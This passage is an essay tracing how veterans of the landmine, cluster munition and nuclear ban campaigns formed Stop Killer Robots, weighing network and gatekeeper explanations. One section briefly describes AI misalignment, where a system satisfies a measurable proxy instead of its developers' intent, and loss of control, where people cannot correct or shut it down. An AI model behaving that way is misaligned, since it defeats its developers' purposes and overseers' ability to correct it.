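# How Landmine, Cluster Munition and Nuclear Campaigners Shaped the Debate on AI Risk

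## The weapons ban campaigns and the two debates about AI risk

Since about 2012, organisations known for their campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have also campaigned on artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known result is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. It wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Nuclear disarmament groups later took up AI too. People who fear superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) also took up the issue, and some of their treaty proposals draw on the older weapons bans.

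Most of the older campaigns practised what their members call humanitarian disarmament, which means banning or restricting weapons because of the harm they do to people, with campaign groups and willing states in the lead. In arms control, by contrast, states negotiate limits on weapons for the sake of security and stability, and the great powers usually have to take part, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they capped their nuclear missiles. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch drew this distinction when she said "We don't do arms control," as quoted in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, a network study of six campaigns (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019).

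### Landmines

Armies had used landmines since the Crimean War and the American Civil War, long before there was a global campaign against them. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, attributes the campaign's timing to the end of the Cold War, when people could look past the danger of nuclear war and ask which weapons had done most damage to civilian life. Refugee, medical and development organisations already knew the damage landmines did, because they were rearranging their programmes around tens of millions of mines in dozens of countries.

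Jody Williams coordinated the campaign, so her account is an insider's. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation hired her in 1991 to organise a coalition, and six groups formally founded it in October 1992. The Nobel Prize website's history, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, lists the other five as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights. The coalition had no secretariat or central office. Each member chose the work that suited its mandate and country, and regular meetings ended in concrete plans. By 1999 the coalition had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

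The founders of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted a total ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, at first preferred a milder option, mines that self-destruct after a time, and endorsed a ban only in February 1994. The campaign's *Why the ban on landmines* explains that the founders thought a technical fix was hopeless because a civilian's footstep can set off a mine just as a soldier's can.

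To make that case, the campaigners had to change how people thought of mines. Military officers regarded them as a cheap, legal and useful means of defence. Doctors and field workers supplied counts of the dead and the amputees, estimates of lost farmland and of the cost of caring for survivors, and photographs of the victims. Other studies challenged the military argument directly, finding that mines had little effect on how wars ended.

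The campaign first tried the ordinary diplomatic route, through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already restricted mines. Its members, who meet in Geneva, held a conference in 1995 and 1996 to revise the rules. By custom they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. More than 40 states supported a total ban by the time the conference closed on 3 May 1996, but it only tightened the restrictions. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall "widespread dismay" at the result. Both men were ICRC lawyers who took part in the negotiations that followed.

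Those negotiations began with an undiplomatic invitation from the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy. In October 1996, at the end of a strategy meeting that Canada hosted in Ottawa for pro-ban governments, he asked every government to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a ban, and the invitation surprised the delegates. Williams writes that even the truly pro-ban states "were horrified".

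The Ottawa process moved the work out of the CCW and into a series of conferences with sympathetic hosts. Austria wrote a draft and revised it twice. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the text in Vienna in February 1997, and 156 states sent delegates to Brussels in June. There, 97 states signed a declaration setting out the essentials of a total ban. Only states that supported the declaration could participate fully in the final conference, in Oslo in September. Others could attend as observers, without a vote. The Oslo rules also allowed a two-thirds majority to settle a question when states could not reach consensus.

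Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the chairman in Oslo never held a vote. The two-thirds rule still mattered, because delegations could tell how a vote would go. The United States wanted exceptions for its mines in Korea and for a weapon that mixed anti-tank with antipersonnel mines. Under a consensus rule, it could have held out for them. But the African delegations made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the exceptions a two-thirds majority, and the United States withdrew.

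The two traditions disagreed over verification. Some governments wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties. Others, along with the ICRC, regarded the text as humanitarian law and thought a clear rule mattered more than a way to catch violators. The ICRC pointed out that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons that had no verification provisions. The final text was closer to the ICRC's position, and one senior source complained to Velin that its loose provisions on definition and verification had cut the process off from Russia, China and India, none of which took a full part in Oslo. An arms control negotiator would see that as a failure, but the campaigners were betting that a strict rule would change the conduct even of states that refused to sign it.

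In December 1997, 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, and it became binding law in March 1999. Williams and the campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. It is hard to tell from the participants' own accounts how much credit the method deserves. Maslen and Herby also mention the skill of the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled that many had expected the Ottawa process to be a one-off.

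### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

In October 1995, before it disappointed the landmine campaigners, the same CCW conference adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, which armies had not yet brought into wide use. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the matter in 1986, and the ICRC convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to examine the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. There was no large group of victims to photograph, so the case for a ban rested on the injury itself, which is easy to imagine and which surgeons cannot repair. The ICRC worked mainly by persuading governments in private. The United States first opposed the ban and later supported it, but obtained a narrow text that does not cover accidental blinding or the many other military uses of lasers.

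The laser ban therefore differs from the landmine ban in almost every way that matters strategically. It was preventive, it went through the CCW by consensus, and a superpower backed it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons value it because it was preventive, and Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* cites it as a precedent for banning a weapon in advance.

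Cluster munitions looked much more like mines. A bomb or shell scatters explosive bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to go off can kill whoever finds them years later. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch documented the problem after NATO and Serb forces used the weapons in Kosovo in 1999, and campaigners launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, its steering group consisted of the landmine campaign's steering committee plus the peace group PAX.

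Even so, the members did not immediately copy the earlier demand for a ban. Human Rights Watch, Landmine Action and the Mines Advisory Group at first opposed banning cluster munitions and wanted a moratorium on their production and sale. Human Rights Watch doubted that it was wise to press for new rules while governments were ignoring the existing ones. John Borrie, then in the ICRC's arms unit, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that three people changed the coalition's position in 2004 and 2005: Richard Moyes, Thomas Nash and Rae McGrath, the founder of the Mines Advisory Group. All three had worked in or around the landmine campaign.

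The issue became urgent in the summer of 2006, when Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon during the war there. The Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* puts the number of bomblets that failed to explode at perhaps a million. That November, the members of the CCW again could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Norway announced on the last day of their conference that it would start a process outside the CCW, according to the United Nations history of the cluster treaty.

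The Oslo process closely followed the Ottawa process on landmines. In February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Attendance grew from 49 states in Oslo to 68 in Lima and 138 in Vienna. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, notes that a declaration drawn up at Wellington in February 2008 moved governments from discussion towards formal negotiation, as the Brussels declaration had done for mines.

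Field evidence again settled an argument that looked technical. Several governments, including Britain and France, wanted to exempt munitions they considered accurate and reliable, and some thought a self-destruct mechanism should be enough. A Norwegian defence laboratory, the aid group Norwegian People's Aid and a British bomb disposal expert then studied one bomblet with such a mechanism, the M85. They combined Norwegian test data with surveys of the ground in Lebanon where Israel had used it, and showed that the mechanism did not make the weapon acceptable. Survivors made the moral case in person. In *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie (2009) credits them with a powerful effect on even the most hardened delegates.

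In Dublin on 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty, and 94 signed it when it opened for signature that December, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Global ban*. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed out of the process. The United States still influenced the text through its allies, who secured an article on joint military operations with countries outside the treaty. The coalition sharply criticized that article.

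### Moving the method to nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were a better test of how widely the landmine method could be applied than cluster munitions, whose bomblets are much like mines. A doctors' organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, called for a global campaign in 2006, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in April 2007. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe its early material as coming from the older peace movement. Marchers at a rally in Melbourne carried the slogan "Peace Not War", and the website called nuclear weapons "illegal, immoral and genocidal" and questioned whether deterrence was reliable.

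In 2010 ICAN changed its argument to focus on the effects of nuclear weapons on health, societies and the environment, and called for a ban on humanitarian grounds. Campaigners gathered testimony and medical reports from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and data from health experts on the long-term dangers of radiation. This approach suited nuclear weapons less well than landmines, because landmine campaigners could point to people maimed the week before, while nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

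Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen attribute the change to campaigners becoming available after the cluster munition treaty came into force in August 2010. Until then, Nash told them, his coalition's members were busy collecting ratifications and paid little attention to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they began to join ICAN, bringing their contacts and their way of arguing. Nash and Moyes founded the organisation Article 36 in 2011, and in 2012 it joined ICAN's new steering committee alongside Norwegian People's Aid and other veterans of the earlier campaigns.

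The dates fit only loosely, because the new argument appeared in 2010, two years before the new committee. The formal takeover therefore cannot have caused the change, though informal contact may have. Physicians had also started the campaign, so medical arguments were already familiar to it. Still, the case shows that identifiable people could take a method devised for mines and apply it to a weapon it did not obviously suit. The method contributed to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

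### How scholars describe what the campaigns did

Researchers who study such campaigns use four terms that help explain the AI cases. Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features and remedies stand out over others. For example, people who see landmines as a way to guard a border tend to respond to their faults by wanting better mines, while people who see them as a hazard to farmers and children tend to want to get rid of them.

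Grafting means tying a new demand to a rule or taboo that people already accept. The laws of war had long required armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the campaigners and their allies wanted the Mine Ban Treaty to rest on that principle. Velin reports that Britain and the United States tried to keep any suggestion of this out of the preamble but failed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that grafting explains much about which weapons campaigners choose. They point out that the same groups campaigned on small arms with the same humanitarian arguments, even though soldiers can aim small arms quite well at one person and not another.

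A gatekeeper is an established organisation whose decision to adopt an issue leads others to adopt it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC play this role in disarmament. Neither seriously took up depleted uranium ammunition, for example, and no treaty negotiation on it followed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen object that the ICRC joined the landmine campaign only after it had started, and that neither organisation vetted ICAN. But the landmine case also partly supports Carpenter's view, since Human Rights Watch was one of the campaign's six founders.

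Campaigners hope to influence states outside a treaty through stigmatisation, making a weapon so disreputable that even those states hesitate to use it. Human Rights Watch prefers complete bans to regulation partly because it expects them to create more stigma. The best example of this influence is the United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but announced in 2014 that it would observe nearly all of it. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, attributes this to 25 years in which campaigners and domestic politicians drew American officials into arguing about the harm mines do. Stigma can fade, though. A later US administration dropped the policy in 2020, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Ottawa Treaty*, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw in 2025 and have since left the treaty.

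### Two debates about AI

When these campaigners turned to AI, they entered a discussion in which "risk" had two quite different meanings.

One debate is about harm from AI that people use as a weapon. Even when the machine does exactly what its commander wants, critics may object to his aim or to letting a machine carry it out. Human Rights Watch argues that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, that nobody might be held responsible for unlawful killings, and that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own troops. It seeks a ban on this class of weapons, but the coalition does not oppose military uses of AI in general.

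The other debate concerns harm from AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is difficult because developers train a system towards a goal they can measure, and the system may learn to satisfy the measure without doing what they meant. Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their intentions. This could happen outside the military, for example with a system that writes software or manages a company's accounts. The remedies people propose are research into training and testing, or limits on building the most capable systems.

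Campaigners would want to ban an autonomous weapon even if it were perfectly aligned, and misalignment might also occur in systems that are never used in war. The two debates do overlap, however. Human Rights Watch lists among the supporters of a ban more than 270 scientists who warned that devices run by complex algorithms "could create unstable and unpredictable behavior" when they meet, which is a worry about machines doing what nobody intended. Both debates also use the word "control", but with different meanings, which can cause confusion. Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for meaningful human control, meaning that people should keep enough understanding, time and authority over each use of force to be responsible for it. Researchers who fear loss of control ask whether anyone could stop the system.

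Similarities between the two debates would not be enough to show that one had shaped the other, because anyone who wants a treaty will look for a draft, a conference and some friendly governments. Stronger evidence would be that the same people had worked on both, or that a later campaigner had named an earlier treaty as the model before settling on a demand. The nuclear case suggests also checking how well an argument suits its new subject. People might have thought of a well-suited argument themselves, but if they use one that suits the subject badly, they are more likely to have borrowed it. A common source has to be ruled out too, since people who worry about superintelligence could have learned from nuclear arms control without any help from the landmine campaign.

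Whether attention to weapons came at the expense of alignment is a separate question, but the older campaigns show that one cause can crowd out another. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International tried to start a global campaign on small arms but found little interest while their colleagues were busy with landmines. The campaign got going in October 1998, after the Mine Ban Treaty had been signed. Work on cluster munitions delayed work on nuclear weapons in the same way, if Nash remembers correctly. In both cases, the same few people would have done the work on either subject. For AI, the comparable evidence would be staff, money or conference time that went to weapons and would otherwise have gone to alignment. This is hard to establish, because a disarmament lawyer in Geneva would probably not have worked on how to train AI systems instead.

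## How a call for arms control became a campaign to ban killer robots

Academics asked for rules on armed robots before any disarmament organisation did. A few scholars had called for a ban by 2004, but the effort that led to Stop Killer Robots began in August 2007, while governments were negotiating over cluster munitions. That month Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, published *Robot wars are a reality*, a Guardian article about the robots that armed forces were planning. He objected to leaving decisions about human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid", and suspected that armies would blame the machines for fatal mistakes. Prices were falling, so a robot arms race might soon be hard to stop, and he asked for "international legislation and a code of ethics" to prevent it.

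### Four academics propose an arms control regime

Sharkey found three allies who had been writing about the same subject: Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology in New York; and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. In September 2009 they met in Sheffield, with one joining remotely, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, recall that American military plans had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, but that governments had not begun to discuss them with one another.

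In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the four founders asked governments to begin discussing an arms control regime for military robots. They wanted the talks to consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, because machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also proposed limits on the range and weapons of remotely piloted drones, and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and on robotic weapons in space.

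A year later ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin, where 21 participants signed a more detailed version. They proposed limits on how many remote-controlled armed vehicles of each class a state could field, and on the vehicles' range, endurance and payload. Such limits are typical of arms control, and so were most of their reasons. They feared that armed robots would speed up warfare and destabilise relations between states, though they also mentioned civilians and responsibility for war crimes. In a note to the text they described a "nightmare" in which people lose control of war and security to an armed, autonomous technology. This comes close to what AI safety researchers call loss of control, although the Berlin group had only weapons in mind.

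In ICRAC's own documents, its founders listed a prohibition of armed autonomous robots from the first day, but as one item in a larger regime that would also have limited drones. This does not quite fit Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's description of ICRAC as wanting regulation where the later coalition wanted a ban.

In April 2013 Asaro told a conference of campaigners that ICRAC's founders had also looked to the Mine Ban Treaty when they considered what their group should be like, and "knew we needed a bunch of NGOs" (non-governmental organisations). They had only a sketchy idea of what such organisations did. Asaro was recalling this four years later, in a room full of people who had worked on that treaty, and may have said it to be polite. But if he remembered correctly, the academics were hoping for help from the landmine campaigners well before they got it.

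### Refusals and first signs of interest

For several years hardly anyone listened. Sharkey told the same conference that the work had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel most of the time" (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). When ICRAC met in Berlin, The Register (2010), a British technology news site, mocked the members' qualifications and wrote that "nobody serious" had paid attention to Sharkey's "robofear".

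The established organisations were more courteous, but Charli Carpenter found, in research cited by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both declined to take up the issue and dismissed it as "too science-fiction". Their reluctance was understandable, because both had built their cases against mines and cluster munitions on what investigators and surgeons saw in the field, and no such evidence existed yet.

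Richard Moyes, who had helped turn the cluster munition coalition towards a ban, was an exception. In March 2008, before governments had adopted the cluster munition treaty, he expressed interest in campaigning against autonomous weapons once that work was over. Landmine Action, his employer at the time, gave the idea little support. Altmann and colleagues recall that Moyes also contacted the academics early on and discussed their concerns with other organisations. Even so, according to Carpenter, no non-governmental organisation had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda by the spring of 2011.

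Several people and groups took up the subject in 2011. In April Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign and now chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, published an article calling for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". Williams had come across the subject while writing about drones, was horrified, and decided to talk to other organisations about a campaign like the one against landmines. In May the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, now called PAX, published a report on drones and robots in warfare. In September Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech at San Remo. In October the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham later told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that colleagues there passed it around for about a year "with no particular urgency".

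### From the first contacts to the London launch

Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012 to ask how its concerns related to the laws of war, and the two began working together. On 5 March Article 36, a small organisation that Moyes and Thomas Nash had founded the year before, publicly called for a ban on military systems that can select and attack targets autonomously. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen count this as the first such call by a non-governmental organisation. This is true only if one leaves out ICRAC, whose Berlin workshop had already asked for a prohibition, and treats Williams's article as a personal statement. By 2012 Sharkey too had gone beyond a code of ethics. His paper *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, published in the ICRC's journal, called outright for the prohibition of autonomous lethal targeting.

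The groups agreed to form a coalition at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) gave that date in its launch release, issued only six months after the meeting. ICRAC's founders also place the meeting in October, and in October 2015 Wareham told a UN committee, in a statement for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), that it had taken place three years earlier that month. The date given by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 17 November 2012, is therefore wrong.

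The sources also disagree about who was there. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists seven organisations: ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation that works against weapons of mass destruction. They made themselves the steering committee. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and a Japanese charity, the Association for Aid and Relief, joined soon afterwards, giving the committee nine members when the campaign launched publicly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen list eight, without the Japanese group.

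The correct date puts the founding a month before the report that made the issue widely known. On 19 November Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report by Bonnie Docherty, who had worked on cluster munitions as a lawyer and field researcher. Docherty concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet the main requirements of the laws of war on the battlefields common today, and that it would be unclear who was legally responsible for what they did. They would also remove other checks on killing, because a robot feels no compassion and a dictator could turn it on his own people without fear that it would refuse. Docherty called for a ban before anyone deployed such weapons. Steve Goose, the head of the Human Rights Watch arms division, edited the text, and Williams, who is married to Goose, commented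 on it at length. Sharkey's research supplied key evidence, according to REF's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a British research assessment.

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive, its first public policy on the subject. For up to ten years, the department would generally develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they delivered non-lethal force, though senior officials could waive the rule. Human Rights Watch welcomed this as in effect the world's first moratorium on such weapons. The department can hardly have written the directive in two days, so the report did not cause it. But the timing helped the campaigners, who could now point out that officials in the country they worried about most had doubts too.

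The coalition introduced itself in London on 23 April 2013 under its original name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013) describes a life-size talking robot outside Parliament, surrounded by Sharkey, Williams and other campaigners. About 65 people from 30 groups had met the day before to plan the campaign. By November the coalition had 48 member organisations in 23 countries.

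### What the coalition changed

The demand changed most in scope. ICRAC had proposed a broad arms control regime, including limits on the number and range of remote-controlled drones. The coalition kept only the prohibition of autonomous weapons and expanded it into a comprehensive ban on development, production and use, the formula used in the earlier treaties.

Leaving out drones was delicate, because drones were killing people at the time and the public cared about them. Drone Wars UK, the American peace group CODEPINK and the legal charity Reprieve all sent people to the London conference. Some participants worried that if the campaign blamed autonomous weapons for removing human responsibility, it would seem to approve of weapons that kept a person in charge. Wareham told them that the coalition would not extend its call to armed drones but would talk about them carefully. Asaro, whose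 own group had wanted limits on drones, argued that people could accept the coalition's case and still oppose drones on other grounds.

The reasons for the demand changed as well. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that people opposed killer robots for many reasons: the robots could not tell civilians from soldiers, they would make war more likely, or human beings had a right not to die by a machine's decision. Human Rights Watch had focused on protecting civilians, the argument Carpenter thought most likely to impress humanitarian lawyers and soldiers. One reader objected that this left out the larger danger, including that automated systems "too complex for human comprehension" might start a war on their own. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners pick the part of an argument that suits their audience, and that Human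 Rights Watch must argue from human rights and humanitarian law under its mandate.

Wareham made the same point more bluntly when she told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that Human Rights Watch does not do arms control, adding, "What we do is humanitarian disarmament." Still, the coalition kept some of ICRAC's concerns. Its launch release listed four dangers: violations of the laws of war, the lack of anyone to hold responsible, an arms race, and a greater readiness to go to war. ICRAC had raised the last two in 2009 and 2010.

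The new campaign took its methods almost entirely from the earlier ones. Williams reminded the conference that the landmine campaign had held its first conference in London twenty years before. Goose told participants that they would succeed partly because "we know how to campaign", and set out the familiar plan of a broad coalition, a core group of friendly governments, and help from the ICRC and UN agencies. He also recommended the ban on blinding lasers as a model. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada said that campaigners had learned from landmines not to wait for a global crisis.

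The conference programme shows how the academics and the campaigners divided the work. The morning workshops dealt with why a ban was needed, and Sharkey helped lead the one on technical questions and Asaro the one on ethics. Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and IKV Pax Christi ran all the afternoon workshops, which dealt with how to get a ban. Of the coalition's five principal spokespeople, only Sharkey had not worked on the landmine or cluster munition treaties. ICRAC kept a seat on the steering committee, and in October 2013 it published a call for a ban signed by 272 scientists, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported. But Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition from the start until 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*.

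Brian Wood of Amnesty International, which had just joined, was uneasy in London about how much came from the older campaigns, and asked the others to also study what was different about robots. Dozens of countries had manufactured simple devices like landmines, but only a few were developing autonomous weapons, among them the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Those governments would have to take part in the talks, and Wood thought campaigners could win them over only by showing that a ban would make them safer, since others could steal or copy the technology. He suggested looking at agreements on weapons of mass destruction and outer space, and warned that talks outside the UN could be very difficult. Much of this was arms control reasoning, though it came from one of the largest human rights organisations in the coalition.

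### Gatekeepers or a circle of professionals

Carpenter began following autonomous weapons in 2007, when they were an example of an issue nobody had taken up. Her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) examines why a few organisations have so much influence over which problems others campaign on, and how they decide to use that influence, according to an excerpt on Duck of Minerva. Her answer, known as agenda vetting, is that people who care about a problem take it to the organisations at the centre of a network, and if these gatekeepers turn it down, smaller groups stay away too. Carpenter applies this to killer robots in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Campaign groups had "virtually ignored" ICRAC's calls before Human Rights Watch published its report in 2012. Within a month of the report, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee.

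The campaign's records support part of this. A group of academics with the right contacts, a clear demand and several years of publications had made almost no progress. Within fifteen months of Human Rights Watch first contacting them, an international coalition had formed. But the report cannot have brought in the other organisations, because seven of the nine had formed the committee a month before it was published. If Human Rights Watch made the difference, it did so by deciding privately to work on the issue.

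Scholars disagree about the ICRC's role. Carpenter regards Kellenberger's speech as a turning point that made the subject respectable, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen reread the speech and found it much milder. Kellenberger discussed cyberwarfare and drones first, noted that nobody had yet turned the more advanced systems into weapons, and asked the audience to consider that they might cause fewer civilian casualties than other weapons. He did not call for a ban. The speech may still have encouraged campaigners, since autonomous weapons are harder to dismiss as science fiction when the president of the ICRC talks about them, and the Human Rights Watch memo dates from the following month.

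Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think that Carpenter overrates organisations and underrates the people who move between them. They call these people issue professionals, meaning campaigners whose expertise and contacts are tied to a subject, such as banning weapons, more than to an employer. When one campaign ends, issue professionals look for another that uses the same skills. They also have a reason to start early, because whoever sets up a coalition decides how it presents the issue and whom it lets in. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe this as competition for issue control. On this view, a large organisation may join a cause after smaller groups have taken it up, to avoid losing its say over it.

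To test the idea, they compared six campaigns: three early ones, on landmines, cluster munitions and small arms, and three recent ones, on nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas and killer robots. They began with hyperlink analysis, which uses links between websites as a rough map of the ties between organisations. They recorded how often the websites of each campaign's official partners linked to one another, and calculated which organisations were most central. They then interviewed people at those organisations and asked who mattered in the coalition then and who had mattered earlier. Finally, they traced leading campaigners' careers through LinkedIn and Facebook profiles, and read the campaigns' own material to see how each had presented its issue.

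They expected to find that new coalitions bring together old partners, that they reuse old arguments, and that they start when people become available, whether or not the political moment is favourable. The killer robots campaign fit the first expectation best. By their count, seven of the eight organisations on the steering committee, all except ICRAC, had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or, like Article 36, had leaders who had been. The count leaves out a ninth member, the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan. Including it would strengthen the result, since it had helped persuade its government to give up mines. It is less clear how close the organisations' involvement was. In the launch release, the coalition described Pugwash by its work on weapons of mass destruction and the Women's International League by its work for peace and total disarmament, and did not mention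 landmines for either.

Several campaigners confirmed in interviews that they had joined through people they knew. Ann Feltham of the Campaign Against Arms Trade got involved because she knew people at Human Rights Watch and elsewhere who had worked on landmines, and Daan Kayser of PAX gave a similar account. Laura Boillot of Article 36 said that if you know a skilled campaigner, you try to get that person interested in your issue.

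Some groups that joined the campaign put more effort into other causes. The Women's International League had the highest centrality score in the coalition, yet when the researchers searched the website of its disarmament programme in June 2017, they found 28 mentions of "killer robots" and 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". In the same month Boillot named explosive weapons and the nuclear ban as Article 36's main concerns, although Article 36 had been the first of the established groups to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Boillot also complained that three simultaneous weapons campaigns were sharing the same limited money and attention. Wareham said funding "has just been dropping off".

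### What this says about motives

The network study shows convincingly that the same people kept turning up and using the same approach. It also argues that campaigners were advancing "individual professional interests" and that this explains why they chose an unpromising target, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

A campaigner who has spent fifteen years on mines and cluster bombs may take up killer robots to stay in work for another fifteen, or because someone who knows what weapons do to civilians is quick to see danger in a new one. The campaigner's career would look the same either way. Nash said he and Moyes set up Article 36 because they wanted the freedom to work on "any weapons issue that needed attention", which fits both motives. Moyes had been interested in autonomous weapons since 2008, when hardly anyone else in the field wanted the issue. He can't have been competing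 for it then, though he does seem to have been looking for something to do next.

Campaigners' own accounts are not much better evidence. Williams spoke of horror and Goose of a moral line, but they were addressing people they hoped to recruit. Wareham and Nash gave their interviews in 2016 and 2017, several years after the decisions, and people in human rights organisations are unlikely to tell a researcher that they chose a cause to advance their careers. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) has the same problem because it relies on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of campaign events. These are good ways to learn how campaigners argue, but they cannot settle why they began.

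The dates count against the idea that Human Rights Watch acted because Article 36 had got ahead of it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that Human Rights Watch began its work soon after Article 36's public call in March 2012. But the memo dates from October 2011, and Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC the month before the call. It might have heard privately what Nash and Moyes were planning, since they all knew each other, but nobody has produced evidence of that. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also say that Human Rights Watch invited Sharkey only after it had agreed with its old partners to start a campaign, but the coalition's account places ICRAC at the founding meeting. Human Rights Watch is unlikely to have brought in the technical experts eight months before that meeting if it wanted to keep them from shaping the issue.

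Their explanation of the timing has a further problem. The end of the cluster munition campaign had freed people for new work, but by 2012 many of them were already busy with explosive weapons and nuclear weapons. The authors recognise that the agenda was crowded, and use competition to explain why a third campaign started anyway. Because the theory includes both mechanisms, a campaign would confirm it whether it started in a quiet period or a busy one. The theory would be easier to test if they had also looked at issues that never became campaigns.

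Neglected issues would also test whether campaigners' skills determine which causes they choose. Depleted uranium ammunition, which critics blame for illness in war zones, looks better suited to people trained on landmines than a weapon that does not exist, because they could visit affected places, interview patients and accuse governments. If campaigners simply chose what they knew how to do, we would expect them to have put depleted uranium first. Carpenter studied neglected issues alongside successful ones, so her design is better for explaining why campaigners choose some issues over others, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen can show how a group of people carried a method from one campaign to the next.

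The two explanations overlap, because in 2012 the gatekeeper and the professionals were largely the same people. Human Rights Watch took up the issue of killer robots through its arms division, under Goose and Wareham, who had both worked on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Carpenter is probably right that the issue needed an organisation of that standing, since Article 36 and ICRAC had both called for a ban without starting a coalition. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are probably right about why the coalition wanted one humanitarian ban instead of ICRAC's longer list. Goose and Wareham knew how to win a treaty of that kind, while limits on the range and payload of drones would have required different expertise and probably different partners.

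## From indiscriminate weapons to human control

The coalition based its legal case for a ban on the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, an argument that had worked in two earlier campaigns. Lawyers call a weapon indiscriminate if soldiers cannot aim it at a particular military target or cannot confine its effects to one. Campaigners had called landmines and cluster munitions indiscriminate, and they now said the same of autonomous weapons. They argued that software could not tell a civilian from a soldier, so an autonomous weapon would be unlawful however carefully an army used it.

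*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, follows this argument from the first academic warnings to the coalition's own material in 2019. Rosert and Sauer support a ban, and Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so they were criticising their own side. They found that all the major supporters of a ban put the danger to civilians first. This is doubtful for ICRAC, because the sentence they quote from its Berlin statement mentions dangers "to peace and international security and to civilians", in that order, as one would expect from a group that began with arms control. Their evidence about Human Rights Watch is better, because its report *Losing Humanity* described distinction as "arguably the bedrock principle" of the laws of war.

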